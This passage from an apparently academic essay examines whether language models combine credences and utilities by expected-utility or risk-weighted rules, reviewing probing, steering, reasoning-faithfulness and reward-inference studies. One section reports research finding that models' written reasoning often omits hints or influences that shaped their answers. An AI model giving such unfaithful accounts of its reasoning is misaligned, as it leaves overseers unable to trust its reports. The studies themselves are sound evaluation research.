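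A small change to this procedure produces a different function. Suppose the host imagines the days in pairs and counts only the worse party of each pair. For the garden, the worse party has utility 10 in 25% of pairs (both days are sunny), 2 in 51% (at least one day has drizzle), and 5 in the remaining 24%. The average is 4.72, which is the garden's risk-weighted expected utility (REU) with r(p) = p², even though the host never squares a probability.

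The question of which rule a model uses can therefore be about the function or the procedure. Choices are evidence only about the function, which is all that structural realists mean by a combination rule. Measurements inside a model could be evidence about the procedure. They could also help identify the function, by providing evidence about credences and utilities that does not come from choices.

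### A utility index read from the answer scores

Buchanan and Foster's index is based on the scores that a model gives to the labels "A" and "B" in the last step of its computation. They tested twelve models on portfolios with expected returns of 2% to 18% and standard deviations of 10% to 55%. They read the scores directly from the seven open-weight models. For the five proprietary models, they estimated the scores for most questions from repeated answers. They showed each pair of portfolios in both orders and combined the results to cancel any preference for a position.

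Before estimating any utilities, they ran six checks. A score of 1 is perfect:

| Check | What it requires | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | All the probability goes to the permitted labels | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios get equal probability | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and less risk gets the higher probability | 1.000 for every model |
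| Transitivity | A model that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Continuity | As a portfolio gradually improves from worse than another to better, the model passes through indifference | 1.000 for every model |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a third portfolio that is worse than both leaves the odds between the original two unchanged | 0.122 to 0.920 |

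EU and REU maximisers can both pass all six checks. None of the checks tests the axiom that separates EU from REU, which concerns outcomes that two lotteries share. The last check has a similar name to von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, but the check concerns extra options on the menu.

The low scores are also partly due to scale. If one of two identical portfolios leads by 0.1 points, the reflexivity score is 0.95, and if it leads by 5 points, the score is 0.01. A model with larger gaps between all its scores will therefore do worse, even if the effect of position is no larger relative to the effect of the portfolios. When Buchanan and Foster trained three otherwise identical models to have score gaps in the ratio 1 to 2 to 4, the results on the last check were 0.95, 0.86 and 0.50.

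Position mattered most in close decisions. When one portfolio was better on both return and risk, the open-weight models never chose the same position in both orders. They did so for 14% of pairs that required trading return against risk, and for 42% of pairs designed to be about equally good.

### The quadratic formula

Buchanan and Foster then assumed that a return of x percent has utility x − βx², where β measures aversion to risk. The expected utility of a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ is

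V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

They estimated a positive β for every model, from about 0.003 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B to 0.011 for Mistral's Ministral 3 8B. If the choice is between a portfolio with a 5% return and a standard deviation of 10% and one with a 12% return and a standard deviation of 30%, the formula implies that Qwen takes the riskier portfolio and Ministral the safer one.

For the open-weight models, the formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the score gaps on menus chosen to make the estimates precise, but only 48% to 71% on menus drawn at random. The estimates could also change with the wording. Presenting the portfolios in a compact format reduced the β of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B from 0.0091 to 0.0002.

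The formula assumes EU, and Buchanan and Foster did not fit an alternative. The prompts state no probabilities, so we can apply REU only if we also assume a shape for the returns. If returns follow a bell curve, an REU maximiser with r(p) = p² whose utility equals the return scores a portfolio at about μ − 0.56σ. She wants 5.6 points of extra return to accept a rise in the standard deviation from 10% to 20%, and the same for a rise from 40% to 50%. Under the quadratic formula with β = 0.005, an agent who starts from a 5% return wants 1.6 points for the first rise and 4.9 for the second. We could therefore use the existing scores to test which formula fits better, although the result would also depend on the assumed bell curve.

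Reading the scores directly still requires such assumptions. Buchanan and Foster assume that a gap in scores is proportional to a gap in utility, with the same factor for every menu. Suppose instead that an agent's score is the logarithm of the option's value. Agent A maximises EU with square-root utility, Agent B follows REU, and B's value for any single-prize lottery is the square of A's. The gap between B's scores for two such lotteries is then twice the gap between A's. For example, the gap between an 80% chance of 100 and a 50% chance of 196 is 0.13 for A and 0.27 for B. Since the factor that converts values to scores is unknown, these scores do not distinguish the two agents. The index gives a ranking and some information about strength of preference, but many rules can share both.

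### Training a model to fit a known formula

Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to make its score gaps match the quadratic formula. They set β to 0.0001 in one version and 0.0045 in another. On new menus, their estimates of β were very close to these targets, at 0.000087 and 0.004560, and the formula explained more than 99% of the variation in both versions. They report that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but their standard errors of 0.000003 and 0.000017 put both just outside.

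Reflexivity rose from 0.84 to 0.99 in both versions. This rise is less surprising because the training directly penalised models for favouring a position when the portfolios were identical. It also penalised cycles and changes in the odds when a third portfolio appeared.

We know which function these two models compute because the researchers chose it, but we don't know how the models compute it. The prompt gives two numbers for each portfolio, and the formula uses only those two, so a network could compute μ − β(μ² + σ²) without representing any particular return, how likely it is or how good it would be. We have to look at earlier stages of the computation to find anything that works like a credence or a utility.

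### Decoding a value and showing that it causes a choice

A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes, which are simple formulas applied to the activations, to predict the utilities they had fitted to models' choices. As models got larger, the probes' accuracy at predicting choices approached that of the fitted utilities.

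A successful probe shows that the activations contain information, but the model may not use it. In *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) studied this with four open-weight models and 144 two-player games, each with two actions per player and payoffs from 1 to 4. For each game, they calculated how much more one action would pay on average if the opponent was equally likely to choose either action. Probes could recover which action this incentive favoured from the activations of all four models. But in three of the models, probes could also recover a single payoff from the table, which is of little use on its own.

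Ferraz and colleagues therefore tested whether the internal signal still helped predict choices after accounting for the incentive itself. When the signal was one standard deviation stronger, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 chose the action that game theory recommends about 5 percentage points more often. They found no reliable relationship in the base version. Yet the two versions made almost identical choices, so different procedures can produce nearly the same choices.

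Even a signal that caused the choice would not be evidence for EU over REU in these games. With payoffs of 1 to 4 and an opponent equally likely to play either action, an agent that maximises expected payoff prefers the same action as an REU maximiser with r(p) = p² and utility equal to payoff, unless the expected payoffs are tied.

To show that a signal inside a model causes a choice, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the choice changes. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two open-weight models choose between tasks, such as answering a maths question or writing a story, and fitted a utility to each task. They also trained a probe to predict these utilities from the model's activations. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Google's Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B.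 They then added the probe's pattern to Gemma's activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Gemma chose a given task between 1% and 99% of the time, depending on the direction and strength of the change. A random pattern of the same strength had no effect.

The pattern also changed with Gemma's preferences. It normally gave harmless tasks higher scores than harmful ones, but the order reversed when Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to play an evil character. The order did not reverse for a probe trained on another model's representation of the same text, which suggests that Gemma's pattern represents more than the task's content.

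This is good evidence that something in Gemma works like a utility and helps cause its choices, which gives realists some support. But the utilities were for whole tasks, and the experiment included no gambles, so it doesn't show how Gemma would combine a value with a probability.

Changing a model's choice does not always provide evidence about value. In *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), a model had to pick one of several equally valid numbers, and raising one activation changed its answer from 17 to 15. The case for a value signal in Gemma is stronger because the same pattern also predicted preferences on new topics and tracked preferences as they changed.

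### Steering attitudes to risk

In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) applied similar methods to gambles. They had Gemma-2-9B make 3,000 choices between gambles that paid $0, $50 or $100 with varying probabilities. After each choice, they paired the gamble it chose with a new random one, so the gambles it preferred appeared in more comparisons. From these choices they estimated how strongly the model preferred every possible gamble, and they found a pattern of activations that predicted the estimates.

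Adding this pattern made Gemma take more risks in four well-known choices, such as the one between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a sure $3,000, and subtracting it made Gemma take fewer. A pattern based on words like "danger" and "safety" had little effect.

These shifts do not show which part of the decision changed. Agents A and B both take the sure $3,000. A would take the gamble if we made her utility function linear, and B would if we removed his risk function. Either would also take it if they believed the chance of winning was 90%. Steering also changed how risky Gemma rated activities such as bungee jumping, so it may have affected something like beliefs as well as attitudes.

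Expected utility theory (EU) predicts that if we plot gambles on three fixed prizes in a triangle by their probabilities, the gambles an agent likes equally lie on straight, parallel lines. Zhu and colleagues found that Gemma's preferences resembled neither this pattern nor that of prospect theory. They compared the patterns only visually and used one set of parameters for prospect theory, so a better-fitting version of either theory remains possible.

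Language models may also have no single attitude to risk. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) recovered measures of risk-taking from the activations of two open-weight models as they made decisions, but only weakly. It needed a separate formula for each of its three tasks. If a model stored one risk function and applied it everywhere, we might expect the same formula to work for all three.

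### Changing a probability inside the model

A more direct test would change the probability that a model represents, hold the outcomes fixed and measure how the value of an option changes. Suppose a lottery pays a good prize if it is sunny and a poor one otherwise. We would first look for a pattern of activations that represents the model's credence in sun across many wordings. We could use matching probabilities to measure how much adding a given amount of the pattern changes the credence. We would then raise the credence from 10% to 30% without changing the prompt, and measure the lottery's value on a utility scale built with the trade-off method. We would then swap the prizes and repeat the test.

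The table shows how far the lottery's value lies above the poor prize, as a share of the distance to the good one:

| Lottery | EU: value before and after | REU with r(p) = p²: value before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Good prize if sunny | 10% → 30% | 1% → 9% |
| Poor prize if sunny | 90% → 70% | 81% → 49% |

For an EU maximiser, the value changes in proportion to the credence, by 20 points in each lottery. For an REU maximiser, it changes nonlinearly, by 8 points in one lottery and 32 in the other. Using both lotteries protects against a mistake about the dose, because an EU maximiser's values would still change by equal amounts if the credence had really risen to 25%.

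We could learn the same function by stating different odds in the prompt, if we were sure the model adopted them. The internal change would add evidence about the procedure, because it would show whether the value depends on a represented credence or only on the digits in the prompt. To test for multiplying and adding, we would look for a separate quantity for each outcome that depends on both its credence and its utility, which a host who averages imagined days does not have. Changing one of these quantities should shift the option's total by the same amount.

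Researchers have carried out parts of this experiment. Gilg and colleagues changed the value of whole options, and Zhu and colleagues changed overall willingness to take risks. Ferraz and colleagues strengthened the signal for a difference in expected payoff, and their results varied between models. None of them changed a represented probability while holding the outcomes fixed.

Tests would also benefit from options whose value doesn't come from familiar prizes, since a model can't have memorised how to choose between them. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) attached a positive or negative activation pattern to one of two meaningless "zones", switched the pattern off and let the model choose a zone. In seven open-weight models, the choices shifted in proportion to the dose of the pattern, even when the visible text was identical. An experimenter could offer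 lotteries over such zones.

Patterns for value and for credence may overlap. The pattern that Gilg and colleagues found also separated true statements from false ones, by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma. *The Value Axis* (2026) found a pattern that became stronger for a word when researchers trained a model to prefer that word, and steering along this pattern also changed the model's stated confidence. An intervention meant to change a credence could therefore also change a utility, so experimenters would need to check that the model's choices between sure prizes stayed the same.

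Another obstacle is that a credence represented inside a model may have little effect on its actions. Ferraz and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sobotka and colleagues on games with hidden information, such as an opponent's private card. Models represented the hidden facts internally, sometimes more accurately than in their stated answers, but these representations affected their actions only weakly and inconsistently.

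### Written calculations

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. For example, a model offered an 80% chance of 5,000 or a sure 3,500 might write that 0.8 × 5,000 = 4,000, which is more than 3,500, and take the gamble. If this calculation determined the answer, it would show the procedure directly. But the model may have selected the gamble before writing the calculation.

*LIFT* (2025) calls written reasoning faithful if the answer causally depends on the steps in that reasoning. It measures this by altering a step and checking how much less likely the original answer becomes. In the example, we could change 4,000 to 3,000 and see whether the model switches to the sure 3,500.

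Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) found in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* that such edits can exaggerate how much the original step mattered. They gave two small Qwen3 models chains of made-up facts and asked them to write down each link. They then replaced the activations for one written link with those from a run in which that link was different, leaving the text unchanged. If the model was using the link, its final answer should change to a particular new one.

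In the larger model, with 4 billion parameters, replacing a link's activations changed the answer to the predicted one for 76.9% of links. Replacing activations at random positions did so 11.3% of the time. Editing the text did so in 88.2% of cases, perhaps because the model could reread the altered text. The gap between editing text and replacing activations was largest, at 20 percentage points, for the shortest chains. In the smaller model, the share of links that mattered fell from 68% for chains of two links to 30% for chains of six.

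*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites Young's study of 12 open-weight models, in which measures of faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on how a model was trained than on its size. None of these figures measures how often a written expected value determines a choice, because a calculation about a gamble is closer to arithmetic than to looking up facts.

A model's stated reasoning can also omit something that affected its answer. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that when reasoning models relied on a hint, they mentioned it less than 20% of the time. An option's position could likewise affect an answer without being mentioned. When Buchanan and Foster asked four models to explain their reasoning before choosing a portfolio, the effect of position grew in all four. For Llama 3.1 8B, the advantage of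 the first position rose from 0.17 to 2.63 points, which raised the odds of choosing the first of two equally good portfolios from nearly even to about 14 to 1. The model's estimated β also fell from 0.0091 to 0.0050, so the preferences measured without reasoning did not carry over.

If altering a written expected value reliably changed a model's choice, that would be better evidence that the model multiplies and adds than any pattern of choices. The evidence would apply only to problems with stated odds and payoffs, since a model that diagnoses a patient, for example, may write no utilities. Even for gambles, the calculation might guide the choice only because the model has recognised a textbook exercise. We could test this by replacing the calculation with 0.8² × 5,000 = 3,200, which is how Agent B would value the gamble. If the model then took the sure 3,500 without objecting, its choice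 would depend on whatever number the text contained, and it would have followed REU on that occasion as readily as EU.

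## What evaluators of AI systems can conclude

An evaluator can predict a model's choices on menus like those in the test without knowing its combination rule. For example, Agent A (EU with square-root utility) and Agent B (REU with r(p) = p² and utility equal to money) rank all single-prize lotteries the same way, so a formula that fits one agent's choices among such lotteries also predicts the other's choices among new ones. The rule can matter for predicting choices on a new kind of gamble, after the model's beliefs change, or after further training.

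Suppose a language model runs an online shop worth $10,000. It can leave the shop as it is or install an untested update that would raise the shop's worth by $120. There is a 1% chance that the update will corrupt the customer records and reduce the shop's worth to $2,500. If the model's utility depends on what the shop is worth, A and B score the update as follows:

A: 0.99 × √10,120 + 0.01 × √2,500 = 100.09

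B: 2,500 + 0.99² × 7,620 = 9,968

Leaving the shop alone scores √10,000 = 100 for A and 10,000 for B. So A installs the update and B doesn't.

An evaluator who had tested the model only on single prizes and assumed REU would predict that it leaves the shop alone. If the model is like A and a company uses it in 100 such shops, there is a 63% chance that at least one loses its records. Testing the model on a few lotteries with two prizes could reveal the mistake before the company deploys it.

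### After beliefs change or developers retrain the model

The party host and her double, who expects a storm but cares mostly about sunny days, will often keep making the same choices as they learn more. If they hear thunder, each multiplies her credence in each kind of weather by the chance of hearing thunder in that weather, then rescales her credences to add up to 1. As long as they agree about those chances, their scores for the options stay in proportion, so they rank the options the same way.

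The host and her double can choose differently when given new probabilities. Suppose a forecast puts the chances of sun, drizzle and a storm at 30%, 60% and 10%, and both women adopt these numbers as their credences. The host now books the hall, which scores 5 against the garden's 4.7. Her double books the garden, which scores 8.9 against the hall's 6.95. To predict how a model will respond when a user or a forecasting tool supplies a probability, an evaluator therefore has to separate the model's credences from its utilities.

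Retraining can also make similar agents behave differently. Suppose developers train A and B to value every dollar equally, and the training changes only their utilities. A will now pay up to $50 for a coin flip between $100 and nothing. B will still pay at most $25 because it already valued every dollar equally.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Machine learning researchers face a related problem in inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. They represent the goals with a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) combines the reward function with a *planner*, which turns the rewards into behaviour and includes the agent's biases and mistakes.

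Behaviour does not determine how to divide an agent into a reward function and a planner. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. For example, the planner might ignore the reward function and always produce that behaviour. Even an observer who knows what the agent would do in every situation can't rule out any reward function without making assumptions about the planner.

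A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They find three useless explanations that are about as simple as any explanation of the behaviour can be:

- The agent values nothing, and its planner always produces this behaviour.
- The agent gets a reward for doing exactly what it does, and its planner maximises the reward.
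- The agent gets a penalty for doing exactly what it does, and its planner maximises the penalty.

A sensible explanation also has a reversed version that is about as simple. We could describe the party host as wanting a good party and choosing the option with the highest expected utility, or as wanting a terrible party and choosing the option with the lowest. The second description needs only a couple of extra minus signs, so simplicity gives us little reason to reject it.

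The argument that sensible explanations are more complex than the useless ones is less secure, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. They argue that a realistic planner must specify the strength of every human bias, and that people disagree about what counts as a bias. They cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, whose subjects disagreed about which answers to the Allais problem were rational. But a complicated explanation could still be the shortest way to produce complicated behaviour, and simplicity would then favour it over the useless explanations. This objection doesn't remove the problem of mirror images.

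Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about rewards or planners, which observation alone can't provide. Identifying a combination rule also requires such assumptions, because the rule is part of the planner. An evaluator who infers a model's utilities by assuming expected utility is making an assumption about the planner, and if that assumption is wrong, the utilities may be wrong too. Preferring the simpler description does not help much, since A's needs a square root in the utility function and B's needs a square in the risk function.

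The result is less discouraging for evaluators who want to compare EU with REU, because Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner, including one that ignores the reward, which no amount of observation can rule out. EU and REU both restrict how an agent can respond to odds and prizes, so if we know an agent's credences and which outcomes it distinguishes, its choices between the right lotteries can rule out EU for every possible utility function.

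The purpose of the inference also matters. The host and her mirror image make the same choices, so an evaluator who only wants to predict those choices can use either description. But an assistant that used the wrong description to work out what the host wants would ruin her party.

### What data can reveal about a reward

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) assume a known planner and ask what can be learned about the reward function from different kinds of data. Several reward functions usually fit the data, however much of it there is. They argue that this ambiguity is harmless if all the functions that fit lead to the same answer to the question at hand.

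Noiseless comparisons between options with certain results show which options are better, but not by how much. This is not enough to choose well when results are uncertain. Noisy comparisons can show how much better one option is, since an agent makes more mistakes when options are close in value. But this works only if the observer knows exactly how the chance of a mistake depends on the difference in value. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models depend on a similar assumption about noise.

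Skalse and colleagues also prove that two kinds of data leave less ambiguity together than either does alone, if each can distinguish some reward functions that the other can't. This supports measuring beliefs as well as choices.

The ambiguity can become harmful when the environment changes. Suppose a delivery robot takes a route that gets it to the customer on time half the time. Observers know that the robot values the route at 5, but they don't know why. It might get a reward of 10 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late, or the reverse. If roadworks end and the robot now arrives on time 90% of the time, the route is worth 9 under the first reward function and 1 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the odds of an action's results change, a reward function that fitted all the old data of this sort can give the action *any* value. (The proof assumes that rewards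 can depend on an action's result as well as on the action itself.)

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study what happens when the assumed planner is wrong. They note that most methods assume an agent who is indifferent to risk, which many people are not. They work out how far behaviour can depart from several standard planners before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. They also report that experiments by Chan and colleagues in 2021 confirmed that a wrong planner can cause large errors and that a more accurate one reduces them.

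### Coherence as a score and a training penalty

Andrews proposes using representation theorems to measure how coherent a model's choices are. An evaluator generates choice problems, collects the model's answers and measures how badly they violate the theorems' axioms. The evaluator doesn't need to find the model's true credences and utilities or label the correct answers. Developers could also penalize violations during training so that the model learns to give more coherent answers.

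His first penalty is for incoherent probabilities. Suppose a model assigns a 60% chance to rain and a 50% chance to no rain. At these odds, a fair price is 30 cents for a ticket that pays 50 cents if it rains, and 25 cents for one that pays 50 cents if it doesn't. Buying both costs 55 cents and returns 50 cents whatever the weather. The penalty is the largest guaranteed loss per dollar staked, which here is 5 cents.

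The second penalty, for budget choices that no utility function explains, equals 1 minus the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). Andrews acknowledges problems with interpreting this index. An alternative is to measure how much money a trader could extract from the model by exploiting its inconsistent choices, but this amount can jump when a purchase changes slightly.

The third penalty uses the test for expected utility from *Savage in the Market*, which checks for contradictions among pairs of amounts that an investor bought. Andrews relaxes the test by counting a pair only if the smaller amount is less than a fraction e of the larger. The penalty is 1 minus the largest e that leaves no contradiction. For the investor who bought (2, 4) and later (20, 10), the contradiction comes from comparing 4 with 2 and 20 with 10. These pairs drop out once e falls to 0.5, so the penalty is 0.5.

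If the penalty on this third test is zero, EU can explain all the purchases with some credences and some concave utility function. The axiom is necessary and sufficient for such an explanation, so no further test of the same purchases could show a conflict with EU. Passing checks of a few selected properties, such as transitivity, doesn't guarantee that such an explanation exists.

The guarantee covers only the purchases the evaluator collected, and it doesn't identify the combination rule. Someone who follows the affine or multiplicative rule with matching credences gets a penalty of zero whenever an EU maximiser does. Agent B also gets zero if there are two equally likely states and neither security ever costs more than three times as much as the other, because it always buys equal amounts. So does a model that has learned to buy equal amounts of everything regardless of the prices or the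 odds. Developers who train on this penalty would need to vary the problems and check that the model hasn't learned such a shortcut.

Andrews acknowledges three limits. A coherent model could still have terrible beliefs and goals. The choice of axioms matters, because expected utility rules out some behaviour that might be reasonable, such as avoiding bets with unknown odds. And the joint test of beliefs and utilities applies only to money or another single good. He therefore presents the penalties as an addition to human feedback and to checks of whether a model's forecasts come true.

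There is some evidence that coherence and accuracy go together in practice. Andrews cites Paleka and colleagues (2025), who found that models with more consistent forecasts also made more accurate ones. He also reports that when Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the outcomes of its forecasts, it became more consistent, even though the training did not target consistency.

In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) worry that such a penalty could interfere with the training algorithm in unexpected ways. Developers would also have to decide how much weight to give it. They cite Nitsch and colleagues, who show that the CCEI is highly sensitive to how an experiment measures choices. Aguiar and Kashaev prefer to train a model on artificial examples of coherent behaviour.

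### Does the hidden rule matter?

An interpretationist thinks that if a description reliably predicts a model's choices, there is nothing further to know about the model's beliefs and goals. For example, a bear hibernates as if it believes that food is scarce in cold weather, and this description helps us predict what it will do as the climate changes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defends a view of this kind. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) apply it to AI systems. They treat a system as if it had a model of the world and maximised expected utility, and make no claim about how it works inside.

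Aguiar and Kashaev's experiment shows that a description can be useful even when it is not strictly true. They trained Chronos-2, a forecasting model from Amazon, on 40,000 simulated consumers whose choices satisfied GARP, then used it to predict how 154 real people would divide a budget. Only 20 of these people satisfied GARP, yet the training reduced the error in predicting their next choice by 31%. However, the simulated and real consumers faced the same kind of budget, so the experiment did not test whether the training helps with unfamiliar kinds.

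An agent's choices are harder to predict in new environments, even if it certainly maximises expected utility. Bellot and colleagues imagine a medical AI that has learned exactly how well each of two treatments works. Doctors then want to use it for patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of how blood pressure and treatment affect patients, both of which fit everything the AI did and observed in training. Under one model, the first treatment works for 80% of the new patients and the second for 20%. Under the other, the figures are 40% and 80%. Since the AI could have learned either model, its past behaviour doesn't show which treatment it would choose for these patients.

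Observers can rule out more of an agent's possible decisions if the new conditions were common in training, or if the agent has learned from several environments. But Bellot and colleagues prove that observers can rule out nothing from past behaviour if the agent knows only that its environment has changed, and not how. Observers can also rule out less if the agent only approximately maximises expected utility, or if it has learned a goal that differs from the one its developers measure. To predict what a model will do, we therefore need to know what it believes about causes as well as its combination rule.

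A realist will take such cases as a reason to look for the states that produce the choices. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) argues for a similar approach in safety audits of language models, because two reward functions can lead to identical outputs in training and very different behaviour afterwards. Skalse and Abate distinguish copying an agent, which requires only a reward function that leads to the right behaviour, from understanding its motives, which requires the agent's actual reward function.

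Interventions provide another argument for realism. Suppose two models make the same choices on every prompt, and both have a credence of 0.4 in sun. One stores this as 0.4 and follows EU. The other stores it as 10^0.4, or about 2.5, and follows the multiplicative rule. If engineers double the stored number in each model, the first will act on a credence of 0.8 and the second on about 0.7. A structural realist would say that the models had the same credence and stored it differently, but the engineers still need to know which number to change.

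The interpretationist can reply that a complete description should also predict what a model does after such changes. This seems right, but it concedes most of what the realist wanted, since observing an unaltered model may never provide that description. For a model that nobody will alter, and that will face only familiar menus, the interpretationist is right that a successful prediction needs no further support. Developers who intend to edit or retrain a model have good reason to study its internal causes. (Some researchers question whether either side should start from theories of rational choice. Andrews cites Tan and colleagues, who dispute that these theories are a suitable foundation for describing language models.)

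### What a sound report would state

An evaluation of the model that runs the shop could support its conclusion by including the following details:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The assumed rule | EU, with utility equal to a power of the amount of money |
| The rivals fitted to the same choices | REU, with the same family of utility functions and a risk function r(p) = p^k |
| The menus that could separate them | 60 lotteries with two prizes, on which the fitted rules predict different choices |
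| The source of the credences | Odds stated in the prompt, with bets to check that the model acted on them |
| The range of the tests | Prizes from $0 to $100, odds from 10% to 90%, one assigned role, no later training |

Evaluators should compare the rules on choices they did not use for fitting, because REU has an extra parameter and so always fits the original choices at least as well as EU. They should also say whether the model could have recognised the problems from a textbook.

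The source of a credence matters because the prompt, a separate question and a series of bets can give different values. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* is a good example of openness about the source, since readers can see which part of its conclusion depends on the models' stated probabilities.

If several rules or goals fit a model's behaviour equally well, evaluators should report all of them. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* recommends describing the whole set of reward functions that fit the behaviour, which would let developers bound the probability of a harmful action. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) partly does this by estimating how probable different reward functions are. Its method narrows the range as evidence accumulates and identifies unfamiliar prompts on which the inferred goal is unreliable.

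The evaluators could work out what each fitted rule predicts about the shop's update. If A's rule and B's rule both fit the test choices, the evaluators should report that they don't know whether the model would install the update. The tests in the table include no prize above $100 and no chance below 10%. Even if the 60 lotteries had ruled out B's rule, evaluators predicting the model's response to a 1% chance of losing $7,500 would still have to assume that it treats large, rare losses the same way as the small gambles in the test.
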